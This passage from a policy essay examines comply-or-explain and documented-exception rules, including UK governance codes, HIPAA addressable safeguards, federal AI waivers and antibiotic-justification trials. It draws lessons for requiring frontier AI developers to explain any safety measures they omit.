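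The FRC has an interest in that conclusion, and none of these figures has a comparison group. The Cadbury Committee wrote that its code closely reflected existing best practice. About two-thirds of the 250 largest listed companies already had audit committees when the committee recommended them, and others might have created them without a code.

Some of the reported compliance is also false. According to HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021), the FRC found an unexpectedly high number of companies that claimed full compliance but could not show it in their reports. In its 2026 guidance, the FRC again criticises several companies that had neither disclosed nor explained a clear departure from the code.

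This makes the FRC's yearly counts hard to interpret. In its samples, the number of companies that disclosed at least one departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 63, then 28, and then 25 in 2025. Part of this fall probably reflects real change. Many companies used to depart from the provision on aligning executives' pension contributions with those of other staff, but after large investors pressed companies to comply, only three explained such a departure in 2025. Other companies may still depart from the code but no longer disclose it.

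In 2026 the number rose again, to 39 of 100. If the FRC drew both samples at random, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The FRC presents the rise as companies using the Code's flexibility. It could also reflect the new edition of the Code, a different mix of companies, or greater candor about long-standing departures.

### Whether companies explain better

The evidence that explanations improve is much weaker. Arcot and colleagues sorted explanations by whether they contained specific facts about the company that a reader could verify. One that they counted as specific came from BBA, an engineering group, which said it had appointed three new directors within a year and wanted the board to settle before choosing a senior one. They counted Rentokil Initial's explanation that long contracts were "in the best interests of the company" as general.

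Companies gave no explanation for about 17% of departures, although the rules required one. For most provisions, only about a fifth of departures came with a specific explanation. Even those explanations may not make business sense, because the researchers did not assess this. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the published version of the research, also reports rising compliance and frequent use of standard explanations.

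The share of specific explanations grew after 2001, but individual companies rarely improved theirs. Most kept the same explanation year after year until they switched to full compliance. The share grew mainly because companies with poor explanations switched sooner and no longer had to give one.

Explanations were no better elsewhere in Europe. The consultancy RiskMetrics and its partners studied 270 listed companies in 18 member states for the European Commission, according to *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, a summary by GUBERNA, the Belgian directors' institute. The Commission later reported that companies had not sufficiently explained more than 60% of their departures from governance codes. Regulators and large investors still supported comply or explain, according to *Europe* (2009), a Corporate Law and Governance blog post on the findings.

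The FRC's November 2026 review still found the quality of explanations inconsistent, though it praised some companies for setting out the risks of departing from the code and how they were managing them. It also found that reports too often covered only what the board had discussed or decided, and not what changed as a result.

### Whether companies are better run

If explanations reveal something about how a company is run, investors ought to care about them. Arcot and colleagues tested this by comparing the share returns of companies that complied, or gave specific reasons for not complying, with those of companies that gave general reasons or none. The first group returned about 5% more a year. Among companies of similar size and market-to-book ratio, the gap exceeded 12%.

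Compliance alone did not produce a significant difference in returns. Companies that departed from the code and gave specific reasons earned returns similar to those of companies that complied. In related work from 2007, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing outperformed all the others, including those that complied in full.

The researchers concluded that a poor explanation can identify a badly run company, and that investors had not noticed. Attentive investors would have sold the poor explainers' shares until the gap closed. This reading seems reasonable, but a gap of 12% a year is suspiciously large. The researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, although they said it probably differed between the groups.

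The result is also weak evidence about cause and effect. A well-run company may write a good explanation because it thinks carefully about everything, in which case forcing a badly run company to write a better one would not improve its management. A 2016 study of Danish companies by Caspar Rose has the same problem. It found that companies with higher comply-or-explain scores were more profitable, but more profitable companies may also have more time and money to spend on governance. Rose found no such link for the recommendations on risk management and internal controls, which are the most similar to AI safeguards.

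At the supermarket chain Morrisons, for example, shareholders apparently did not object to departures from the code while the company was doing well. Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors, the outside board members who are supposed to check the management. In its 2004 report, the company said that its directors were "mindful" of the code and regularly reviewed the situation. After taking over a rival, Safeway, it issued the first profit warning in its history in July 2004. Over the following year, its shares fell nearly 40% behind the index of the largest British companies.

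Under pressure from shareholders, Morrisons appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. The shareholders had been able to read for years that the company had none, and they had always had the power to act, but they used it only after the losses. MacNeil and Li found a similar pattern in a 2006 study of large British companies, whose investors tended to tolerate departures from the code as long as the shares performed well.

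### Complying to avoid explaining

Critics argue that compliance rose while explanations stayed poor because companies comply to avoid the trouble that explaining invites. In the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*, a former supporter of the rule who worked at the fund manager Standard Life Investments argues that any departure risks angering shareholders and the media, so companies see no point in trying. Large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and lack the staff to discuss each one's circumstances.

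The FRC now largely agrees. When announcing its guidance in March 2026, the FRC (2026) acknowledged that companies, investors and their advisers had come to regard departures from the code with suspicion. It said that companies therefore declare full compliance even where another approach would serve their shareholders better. In the guidance, the FRC calls an explanation better evidence of good governance than "tick box compliance".

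The LSE study supports this account, though it cannot prove a motive. Companies with poor explanations moved to full compliance fastest, as one would expect if they were under pressure to comply but little pressure to explain. Companies that stopped complying almost never gave a specific reason unless the departure was temporary. But some of the companies that moved to full compliance may have done so because the duty to explain made them notice that they had no good reason not to comply, which is how the rule is meant to work.

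Whether this behavior is a problem depends on the safeguard. In the earlier example of the $10 million monitor, the developer bears a tenth of the damage, so it breaks even if the monitor cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, while society breaks even at 0.2. If explaining the omission would cost the developer $6 million in lost customers and hostile questions, installing the monitor costs only $4 million more than leaving it out, so the developer will install it if it cuts the risk by more than 0.8 points. If explaining costs $9 million, the developer's threshold falls to 0.2 points, the same as society's. If explaining costs more than $10 million, the developer would install the monitor even if it didn't reduce the risk at all.

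Because explaining an omission is unpleasant, having to explain discourages companies from omitting measures. Moderate discouragement can be useful when a company would otherwise ignore harm to other people. Corporate governance needs it less, since a badly chosen board mostly harms the shareholders themselves. If readers punish every departure equally, however good the reason, companies have no incentive to write better explanations, and they keep safeguards that do not suit them.

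Arcot and colleagues propose a way to decide which provisions should keep the option to explain. For each provision, they compare the number of specific explanations with the number of unexplained departures. Specific explanations clearly outnumbered unexplained departures for the provisions on senior independent directors and audit committees, which suggests that some companies had real reasons to depart from them. Unexplained departures were more common for the provisions on the number and independence of non-executive directors. Nearly every company already complied with those two, so they thought little would be lost by making them compulsory. A regulator could apply the same test to AI safeguards after collecting a few years of developers' reasons for omitting them.

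### The Nasdaq decision

The British rules are based on the assumption that someone has the right to demand an explanation. In the United States, a federal appeals court struck down a comply-or-explain rule because the regulator had not justified requiring an explanation.

Nasdaq proposed the rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve exchanges' rules, accepted it in August 2021. The rule would have required most companies listed on Nasdaq to have at least two diverse directors or explain why they did not. One was to be a woman, and the other a member of an underrepresented minority or LGBTQ+. It would also have required companies to publish figures on their boards' diversity. Nasdaq said it would not judge the merits of an explanation, so almost any reason would have sufficed. A company that neither met the target nor explained itself could eventually have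 lost its listing.

Two groups challenged the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's board diversity rule, and a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the approval in October 2023. The full court reheard the case, *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC*, and overturned the approval by nine votes to eight on December 11, 2024. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote for the majority that an exchange's rule must relate to the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, such as preventing fraud and manipulation, and that disclosure for its own sake was not one of those purposes. The majority also knew of no established custom in the securities trade that obliged companies to explain why their boards were less diverse than Nasdaq preferred.

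The SEC had accepted that research on the effects of board diversity was inconclusive, and relied largely on the fact that many investors wanted the information. The dissenting judges thought this was enough because Nasdaq is a private body and the SEC has only a limited role in reviewing its rules. Nasdaq decided not to appeal.

The majority in effect applied a reasons-for-adoption rule to the duty to explain, requiring the SEC to justify that duty before companies had to justify their boards. Britain has a very similar requirement in the FCA's listing rules. Companies must say whether women make up at least 40% of the board and hold at least one of four senior positions, and whether at least one director comes from a minority ethnic background. Companies that miss a target must explain why.

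The American court based its decision on the wording of one statute and did not decide whether such a rule would violate the Constitution. The decision does not prevent a legislature from requiring AI developers to explain missing safeguards. But an agency that tried to require this under a general power over disclosure might first have to show how each explanation would serve the law's purpose. That would be easier for a safeguard against cyberattacks than it was for board diversity, though the agency would still need evidence.

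### What frontier AI would need

Comply or explain depends on a code that companies cannot rewrite. A British company that wants to keep its chair beyond the nine-year limit in Provision 19 cannot amend the provision, so it has to explain. A frontier AI company usually writes its own safety framework and can change an inconvenient commitment before breaking it. The EU Code of Practice comes closer to a common external list of measures. Such a list would also need regular revision, because a provision on monitoring AI models goes out of date much faster than one on how long a chair can serve.

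Readers also need comparable companies so that they can tell an unusual circumstance from an excuse. Frontier AI is fairly well suited to this because only a handful of developers build the most capable models, and they sell similar products. If all but one of them run a monitor, readers can ask what is different about that one. They could also read every explanation closely, which an index fund with thousands of holdings cannot do. The comparison is harder when developers test their models in different ways or describe the same safeguard in different terms.

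Frontier AI mostly lacks readers of companies' explanations who have both the power to act and a reason to use it. Shareholders in an AI company may have votes, but most of the damage from a missing monitor would fall on other people, and the shareholders might profit from an early release. The people at risk can read a system card but cannot vote out the board. Large customers and insurers have some leverage, and a regulator could have more if the law allowed it to reject a poor rationale. Even then, readers with enough power may wait until something goes wrong before they act, as happened at Morrisons.

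Annual reporting would be too slow, since a model may be in use for months before the explanation appears. Provision 9 of the UK Code is a better precedent. If a board exceptionally wants its chief executive to become chair, it should consult major shareholders beforehand and publish its reasons at the time of the appointment. An AI developer could likewise explain to an outside reviewer why it omitted a safety measure before releasing the model, while there is still time to add the measure.

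## Documented exceptions in US health data rules and federal agency AI

British listed companies publish their reasons for departing from the governance code, though many are boilerplate. Under one US rule, hospitals and clinics may leave out certain protections for patient data if they record why, but they keep the record in their own files. Under another, federal agencies may skip certain precautions for high-risk AI if a senior official approves a written waiver, and they must publish a summary of the waiver.

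### Addressable safeguards

The HIPAA Security Rule, named after the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, governs how health care providers, insurers and their contractors protect electronic patient data. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013. It contains broad standards, such as controlling who has access to the data, and more detailed "implementation specifications" for meeting them. Some specifications are "required", while others, including the encryption of stored data, are "addressable".

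Section 164.306(d)(3) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires an organization to adopt the measure in an addressable specification if it is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise, the organization must document why it is not, and adopt an equivalent alternative if that would be reasonable and appropriate. HHS says in its published answers to common questions that an organization may adopt the measure, adopt an alternative that serves the same purpose, or adopt neither, but must document its choice in every case.

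The organization therefore has to adopt the safeguard unless it can justify leaving it out. It may consider its size and capabilities, its existing technology, the cost, and the probability and seriousness of the risk. This is stricter than "comply or explain" because the reasons have to be good and the organization may still have to adopt an alternative. But nobody outside the organization has to approve the decision. The Office for Civil Rights, the part of HHS that enforces the rule, normally sees the reasons only if it investigates, often after a breach.

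### A clinic that does not encrypt its laptops

Suppose a clinic manager would rather not encrypt ten laptops, each holding the records of 2,000 patients. The manager first has to estimate how much encryption would reduce the risk and what it would cost.

CHIME (2025), an association of hospital technology executives, quotes HHS figures that imply a breach costs about $500 per person affected ($35 is 7% of the cost). At that rate, losing one laptop would cost about $1 million. If encryption costs $100 a year per laptop and would prevent that loss, it pays for itself when a laptop's chance of being stolen in a given year is above 1 in 10,000. Laptops go missing far more often than that, so the clinic could not reasonably write that encryption was too expensive.

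The clinic might have a better reason for not encrypting one of the ten laptops. Perhaps that laptop runs an old ultrasound machine whose software stops working when the disk is encrypted. The clinic would record the problem and what it had tried, and look for an equivalent measure. It could move the patient records to a protected server every evening, delete them from the laptop, and lock the laptop to the machine, so that a thief could get at most one day's records.

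The clinic's reasons can also go out of date. If the manufacturer releases software that works with encryption, for example, the clinic's original explanation no longer holds. The rule requires organizations to review their security measures "as needed" and update the documentation, but it sets no deadline for doing so.

### What happened to organizations with poor reasons

Concentra, a national chain of clinics, knew that many of its laptops were unencrypted. According to its settlement agreement with HHS, a project report in October 2008 showed that it had encrypted 434 of 597 laptops. HHS faulted the company for not adequately fixing the problem until June 2012, when it completed an inventory and began encrypting the rest. According to HHS's *Stolen Laptops Lead to Important HIPAA Settlements*, Concentra paid $1,725,220. It did not admit liability.

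The payment was about $10,600 for each of the 163 laptops that were unencrypted in 2008. At the clinic's price of $100 per laptop, encrypting all of them for one year would have cost $16,300, which would have been worth paying to avoid even a 1% chance of the settlement. The penalty was large enough to encourage encryption if companies expected HHS to find out.

In another case, Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, agreed in 2020 to pay $1.04 million after the theft of an unencrypted laptop. Thomson Reuters' *Failure to Encrypt or Track Devices Leads to $1,040,000 HIPAA Settlement* notes that Lifespan had already determined that encrypting its laptops was reasonable and appropriate. Under the rule, that finding required it to encrypt them.

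Written assessments can therefore help a regulator, because they show what an organization knew. But organizations may respond by writing less candidly. A clinic breaks the rule if it writes nothing, but a vague assessment gives investigators less to use against it than a candid one. An AI developer would likewise give investigators more to use against it if its engineers recorded that a missing monitor was probably worth installing.

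HHS lost its most prominent case of this kind, against the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. In 2011 the hospital rated its lack of organization-wide laptop encryption as a high risk, according to an account published by Mondaq (2021). It later lost patient data on a stolen laptop and two missing USB drives. HHS sought a penalty of $4,348,000, finding that the hospital had neither properly encrypted its devices nor taken the alternative of documenting why encryption was not feasible and adopting an equivalent measure.

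The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the penalty in January 2021. The regulation called for "a mechanism" to encrypt data, and the court held that MD Anderson had one because it had an encryption policy and gave its staff the tools to follow it. The rule did not say that the mechanism had to cover every device. The court also objected that HHS had not penalized other organizations in similar cases. The hospital's missing rationale did not matter because the court did not think MD Anderson had omitted the safeguard.

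A rule about omissions therefore has to define what counts as having the safeguard. Otherwise, an AI developer that monitors a tenth of its traffic could say that it has a monitor and owes no explanation for the rest.

### The proposal to end the distinction

In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, HHS proposed to end the distinction between required and addressable specifications. Organizations would have to meet all of them, with specific and limited exceptions. *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) gives two main reasons.

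HHS believes that many organizations misread "addressable" as optional, and so leave out measures that would have been reasonable for them to adopt. It also worries that they have focused on the cost of a safeguard and neglected other factors, such as the probability of harm.

HHS's guidance may have contributed to the misreading. The proposal says the rule has always let organizations choose how to meet a specification, but not whether to meet it. Yet HHS's published answer says an organization may adopt neither the measure nor an alternative, which a clinic manager could easily take as permission to do nothing.

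The second reason is that most software now includes encryption, and HHS says affordable products can add it where it is missing. Most organizations should therefore have encrypted their data already, and making each one analyze separately whether to do so achieves little. British regulators rely on "relevant good practice" in much the same way. HHS would also expect organizations to consider whether a control had become so common that omitting it would be unreasonable.

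HHS's evidence of misuse comes mainly from its investigations and its dealings with the industry. Organizations under investigation have often had a breach or a complaint, so they probably comply less well than average. The proposal also doesn't include a count of how many organizations documented a good reason, a bad one or none. The evidence reasonably supports the claim that the exception has been abused, but it does not show how often.

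Abolishing the exception would not guarantee that organizations adopt the safeguards either. Every organization must already analyze the risks to its data, and an explanation is not an acceptable substitute. But HHS reports that organizations generally do not carry out every part of the risk management process. In 2003, HHS chose not to require an inventory of equipment because it thought organizations would realize they needed one to analyze their risks. Nearly 20 years of enforcement showed that they routinely skipped it. Neglect may explain some of the failures that HHS attributes to the word "addressable."

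In 2022 the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS, recommended a milder reform that would require organizations to adopt either the specified measure or a documented, reasonable alternative. This would have removed the option of doing neither but still allowed the clinic's workaround for its ultrasound laptop. HHS cited the recommendation in support of its own proposal, which went further. It admitted that this would make the rule less flexible, though organizations could still choose among products and methods. For instance, a small practice could move its records to a cloud service that handles much of the security.

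### What the objectors said

Health care organizations mostly objected to the loss of discretion and the cost. The Association of American Medical Colleges asked HHS in its comments to keep the two categories (AAMC (2025)). It argued that a small provider should be able to conclude that its risks do not justify a costly measure, and that large hospital systems with limited money should be free to protect their most important systems first.

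The National Rural Health Association called mandatory encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, "prohibitively expensive" for rural providers. It asked HHS to keep addressable specifications for those providers, give them at least three years to comply, and offer financial help (NRHA, 2025). The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association made a similar request for small practices, pointing out that large hospitals hold much more patient data and can more easily absorb the cost (ASHA, 2025).

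However, NRHA itself says that small rural hospitals are more susceptible to cyberattacks than larger ones, partly because they cannot afford modern equipment. Their patients need protection as much as other patients do, so the argument supports subsidies and longer deadlines better than a permanent exception.

HHS estimated that the whole proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. It calculated that the changes would pay for themselves if they cut the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. CHIME called this analysis speculative because HHS had not shown that the requirements would reduce breaches. It also ridiculed the estimate that an organization would need an average of 1.5 hours to deploy multi-factor authentication. CHIME prefers incentives for hospitals that adopt good practices, and noted that a law signed in January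 2021 already requires HHS to consider such practices when it enforces the rule.

The objectors are more convincing about some safeguards than others. An hour and a half seems far too little for a hospital with thousands of staff and many old systems, and dividing a large hospital's network into separate segments could take years. But encrypting a new laptop is cheap almost everywhere. A sensible rule could require the measures that nearly every organization can afford and let organizations explain why they omitted those whose cost varies widely. HHS would also have fewer explanations to check.

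### Where the proposal stands

The proposal is still not final, so encryption remains addressable. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The department had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026. *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), a July note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that HHS has moved the rule from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The firm suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the changes, probably the less controversial ones.

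Some of the industry wants HHS to be more specific. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" but does not name any. Makers of health record software complain in the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), published in November, that this leaves organizations to guess what compliance means. They want HHS to refer to a set of practices that government and industry wrote together. But the main publications in that set date from 2023, which shows how quickly an official list of safeguards can fall behind if nobody maintains it.

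### Waivers for government AI

Federal agencies work under a similar rule when they use AI in ways that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, such as deciding who receives a benefit. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set minimum practices for such systems in memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had to assess a system's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, monitor it in use and train its operators. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which calls these systems "high-impact" and gave agencies a year to adopt a revised list of practices. An agency that does not follow the practices must stop using the system unless it has a waiver.

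Both memoranda allow an agency to waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must make this finding in writing and base it on a risk assessment of the particular system. For example, the required tests for a new AI system that detects wildfires in satellite images might not finish until the fire season is over. The agency could argue that waiting would endanger more people than using the partly tested system with staff checking each alert.

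These grounds are narrower than those in the HIPAA rule, which lets a clinic count cost among its reasons. An agency has to show that the precaution would do harm or obstruct essential work. But "unacceptable impediment" is vague, and an agency short of money or staff might try to claim that ordinary inconvenience qualifies.

The agency's chief AI officer decides whether to grant the waiver. This is a stronger check than the clinic's, where the manager who wants to save the money may also write the justification. But the officer works for the agency that wants the waiver, and both memoranda make the officer responsible for promoting the use of AI there. OMB does not have to approve the waiver. The officer must report it within 30 days, with the reasons and supporting evidence, so OMB can object only after the agency has started to rely on it.

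Neither kind of exception has a fixed end date. The chief AI officer must reconsider a waiver if the system or its use changes significantly, and must confirm every year that it is still valid. The HIPAA rule has no such timetable, but HHS has proposed one for several safeguards. Under the 2024 memorandum, OMB could also give an agency up to one more year to comply if the agency explained the delay, described how it would limit the risk in the meantime, and submitted a plan for catching up. Such an extension suits a late safeguard because the developer or agency has to say when it will be in place.

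The public can learn more about agencies' exceptions than about clinics'. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, or state that they have none. Patients have no general right to know that a clinic decided against encryption, and may find out only when it notifies them of a breach, such as a stolen laptop. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, also requires organizations to justify excluding any of its listed controls. They do so in a "statement of applicability", which auditors check but organizations need not publish.

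Published waivers do not cover every missing precaution. An agency that decides its system is not high-impact does not have to follow the minimum practices, so it needs no waiver. A short list of waivers could mean that an agency follows the practices everywhere or that it classifies few systems as high-impact. A reader would have to check the classifications to tell which. Capability thresholds have the same weakness when companies apply them to their own models.

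Secrecy about omitted security measures has one real advantage, which is that it avoids showing attackers where the gaps are. A clinic would help thieves by announcing which laptops it had left unencrypted, just as an AI developer would help attackers by describing exactly which attacks its missing monitor would have caught. The waiver system addresses this by having agencies send the evidence to OMB and publish only a summary. A developer could likewise publish only a summary of its reasons for omitting a measure, as long as somebody with the power to object received the full version before the model's release.

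## Experiments on whether writing down reasons changes decisions

Governance codes and patient data rules apply to almost every organization in their scope, so it is hard to tell what those organizations would have done without a duty to explain. Researchers can answer that question with a randomized trial in which only some people have to give reasons. The best evidence of this kind comes from American primary care, where researchers made clinicians justify certain antibiotic prescriptions in writing.

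### The antibiotic trial

Most antibiotics prescribed in the United States are for respiratory infections, and about half of those prescriptions are for infections that antibiotics do not help, according to Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017). The drugs can have side effects, and overuse helps resistant bacteria spread. Education and published guidelines had largely failed to change how doctors prescribed.

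Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three other approaches in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three for 18 months.

One approach was a prompt in the electronic health record that asked clinicians to type a reason when they ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection. The reason then appeared in the patient's record, or the words "no justification given" if the clinician typed nothing. Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to give a reason. The other approaches were an email comparing the clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers, and an on-screen list of treatments other than antibiotics.

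The prompt worked much like a comply-or-explain rule, in that the clinician had to give a reason but nobody had to approve it.

The researchers measured how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits for colds, bronchitis and flu, where guidelines advise against them.

| Approach | Rate at the start | Rate at 18 months | Fall beyond that in control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
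| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not statistically significant |

Having to write a reason lowered inappropriate prescribing by about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), or about one prescription avoided for every 14 visits. Northwestern reports a higher average for written justification and peer comparison, one prescription avoided for every eight patients.

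Prescribing fell by 11 points even in the control practices, where clinicians did not have to give reasons, perhaps because they had also received training and knew that researchers were watching. Without this control group, written reasons would have appeared to cut prescribing by 18 points, more than twice the real effect. The figures on British governance codes have no such control group.

An earlier pilot showed how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the prescribing rate for infections that did not call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers found no significant link between that fall and any of the three approaches. All the clinicians had completed an educational module beforehand. The pilot covered only about 3,000 visits a year, so it could easily have missed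 an effect of the size found in the larger trial.

### What happened when the prompts stopped

The researchers ended all the interventions after 18 months and followed the practices for another year. Linder and colleagues (2017) reported that inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the practices that had required written reasons, while it kept falling in the control practices, from 14.2% to 11.8%. These estimates differ slightly from those in the original trial. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, so about four-fifths of the benefit disappeared within a year.

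Peer comparison had a more lasting effect. Prescribing in those practices rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%, and the difference from the control practices was still statistically significant. Northwestern reports that the researchers suggested the emails had made careful prescribing part of clinicians' "professional self-image", whereas written justification had relied on the prompts. They did not test this explanation. The effect of feedback can also fade. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, which covered 29 other practices, found that a program of education and peer comparison had cut prescribing from 35.2% to 23.0% of visits, but the rate rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback ended.

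The clinicians apparently did not learn to ask themselves for reasons after the software stopped prompting them. That matters less for a safeguard such as a monitor, which keeps running until someone removes it, than for a decision clinicians make again at every visit. But a developer decides again which safeguards to use for each new model, so a duty to explain that applied to only one release might have no effect on the next.

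### Drug alerts and empty reasons

Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and many systems let them override a warning if they give a reason. Doctors have done this millions of times, often with little apparent thought.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined drug-interaction warnings at 36 practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. For life-threatening combinations, the software made the doctor drop one of the drugs. For combinations likely to cause serious but not life-threatening harm, the doctor could continue by choosing a reason from a menu. Doctors overrode 60% of these lesser warnings, even though the hospitals had already removed many false alarms.

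The researchers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Sampling only the most frequent overriders probably makes clinicians in general look worse than they are.

The most common reason doctors gave was "will monitor as recommended", a promise to order a follow-up test. In 121 cases where the override was appropriate and the doctor had made this promise, patients' charts showed that the doctor kept it in only 43, or 36%. The software did not enforce the promise. An AI developer could make the same kind of promise by leaving out a monitor and saying that its staff will review suspicious accounts by hand. The rationale would look convincing at release, but a reader would have to check months later whether the reviews took place.

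Doctors gave even less informative reasons at two Saudi hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4.4 million medication alerts there over two and a half years. Doctors overrode 95% of them. They selected no reason for 38% of the overrides, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates the decision. They entered free text for fewer than one override in 200, and about two-thirds of those entries were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

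Yet when pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides, they judged 79% appropriate. A doctor could give a bad reason for a sound decision, because many of these alerts did not need an answer. About 80% of the alerts warned only that a patient was receiving the same drug twice, which can happen when a doctor combines tablets of different strengths into one dose. The danger lay in overriding the rare alerts that mattered, such as those for drug allergies. Doctors overrode 91% of the allergy alerts, and the pharmacists judged only 23 of the 37 overrides they checked appropriate.

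The pattern holds elsewhere, though the numbers vary widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending partly on the type of alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled results on drug-interaction alerts and estimated that doctors override about 80% of them. Only five of its 44 studies examined patient outcomes.

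Researchers usually blame alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they see too many warnings. Frequent false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit that carries over to real dangers, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. The number of alerts makes this plausible. The Saudi software produced more than three for every drug doctors ordered for inpatients, so ordering ten drugs would produce about 32 alerts. A doctor who spent 20 seconds on each would need about 11 minutes for that one patient. Still, O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent way of measuring fatigue, so how much it contributes is uncertain.

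These studies do not contradict the antibiotic trial. They had no comparison group of doctors who could dismiss the same alerts without giving a reason, and requiring one may have deterred some overrides. The trial also asked for reasons under better conditions. The prompt concerned a single, well-understood mistake, clinicians had to use their own words instead of a menu, and leaving the box empty put an embarrassing note in the record. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, lists similar proposals to reduce alert fatigue by requiring a justification only for high-severity alerts, but the supporting evidence comes from single hospitals.

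### When accountability improves thinking

Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that it could reduce a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. It tended to produce careful, self-critical thinking only when people learned of it before forming an opinion and did not know their audience's views. The audience also had to be reasonably well informed, interested in accuracy and in how people reached their judgment, and entitled to ask for their reasons.

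Each condition removes an easier alternative to careful thought. People who know what the audience wants can simply agree with it. If they do not know, they have to anticipate objections from several directions and may find flaws in their own position. People have much less incentive to think carefully when the audience is ignorant, since a weak argument will satisfy it. People who have already committed themselves have a reputation to protect, so they look for arguments that they were right.

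Experiments show that accountability can improve judgment, but only in limited circumstances. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountability made people's probability estimates more accurate and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments, it made people defensive, or more inclined to put more money into a failing project because they had already spent so much on it. Government Executive (2017) quotes Tetlock as saying that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

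The antibiotic trial fits this theory only in part. Clinicians knew about the prompt in advance, at least after seeing it once, and colleagues who read the record would be well informed. But the clinicians also knew what the guidelines recommended. The prompt may have worked by making them conform, or by making antibiotics slightly harder to order, without improving their thinking. Either effect would more easily explain the rapid relapse afterwards.

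Conformity did no harm in this case because the guidelines were right. Other safeguards are disputed, such as the $10 million monitor, where experts' estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of 100. If a duty to explain merely pushed developers toward the expected answer on such a safeguard, it would help only if that answer were correct.

### What this predicts for companies

If the psychology findings carry over to AI developers, timing should matter most. A developer that waits until just before release to explain in a system card why it left out a monitor has already built the model and set the date, so the staff writing the explanation will mostly defend their employer's decision. They might think harder if they had to submit a draft while the company could still easily add the monitor. Even then, the company would have to choose writers who had not already argued against the monitor.

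The condition about unknown views is awkward for regulators, because good ones normally tell companies what they expect, as Britain's nuclear inspectors do with "relevant good practice". This makes the rules predictable, but companies also learn which answers will please the regulator. Clear expectations make sense for settled safeguards, where conformity is the goal. For disputed safeguards, a developer could submit its reasons to outside specialists whom it had not chosen and whose opinions it did not know.

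Developers should also have to give reasons for only a few omissions. A developer can think seriously about five missing safeguards, but if it had to explain 200, it would probably have someone fill in a template. Tetlock and Mellers warn that rules about how people make decisions can turn into bureaucratic rituals, and that staff may put their effort into looking rigorous. They discuss American intelligence agencies, which in 2007 told analysts to describe the quality of their sources, state their uncertainty and consider alternative explanations. An analyst could meet all of these sensible demands on paper without ever changing a conclusion.

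Judging organizations by results avoids the ritual but creates other problems. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, which hurt the company as a whole. Results are also a poor guide to rare disasters such as severe nuclear accidents. Checking the rationale's factual claims and promises is more practical, as Slight and colleagues did with patients' charts.

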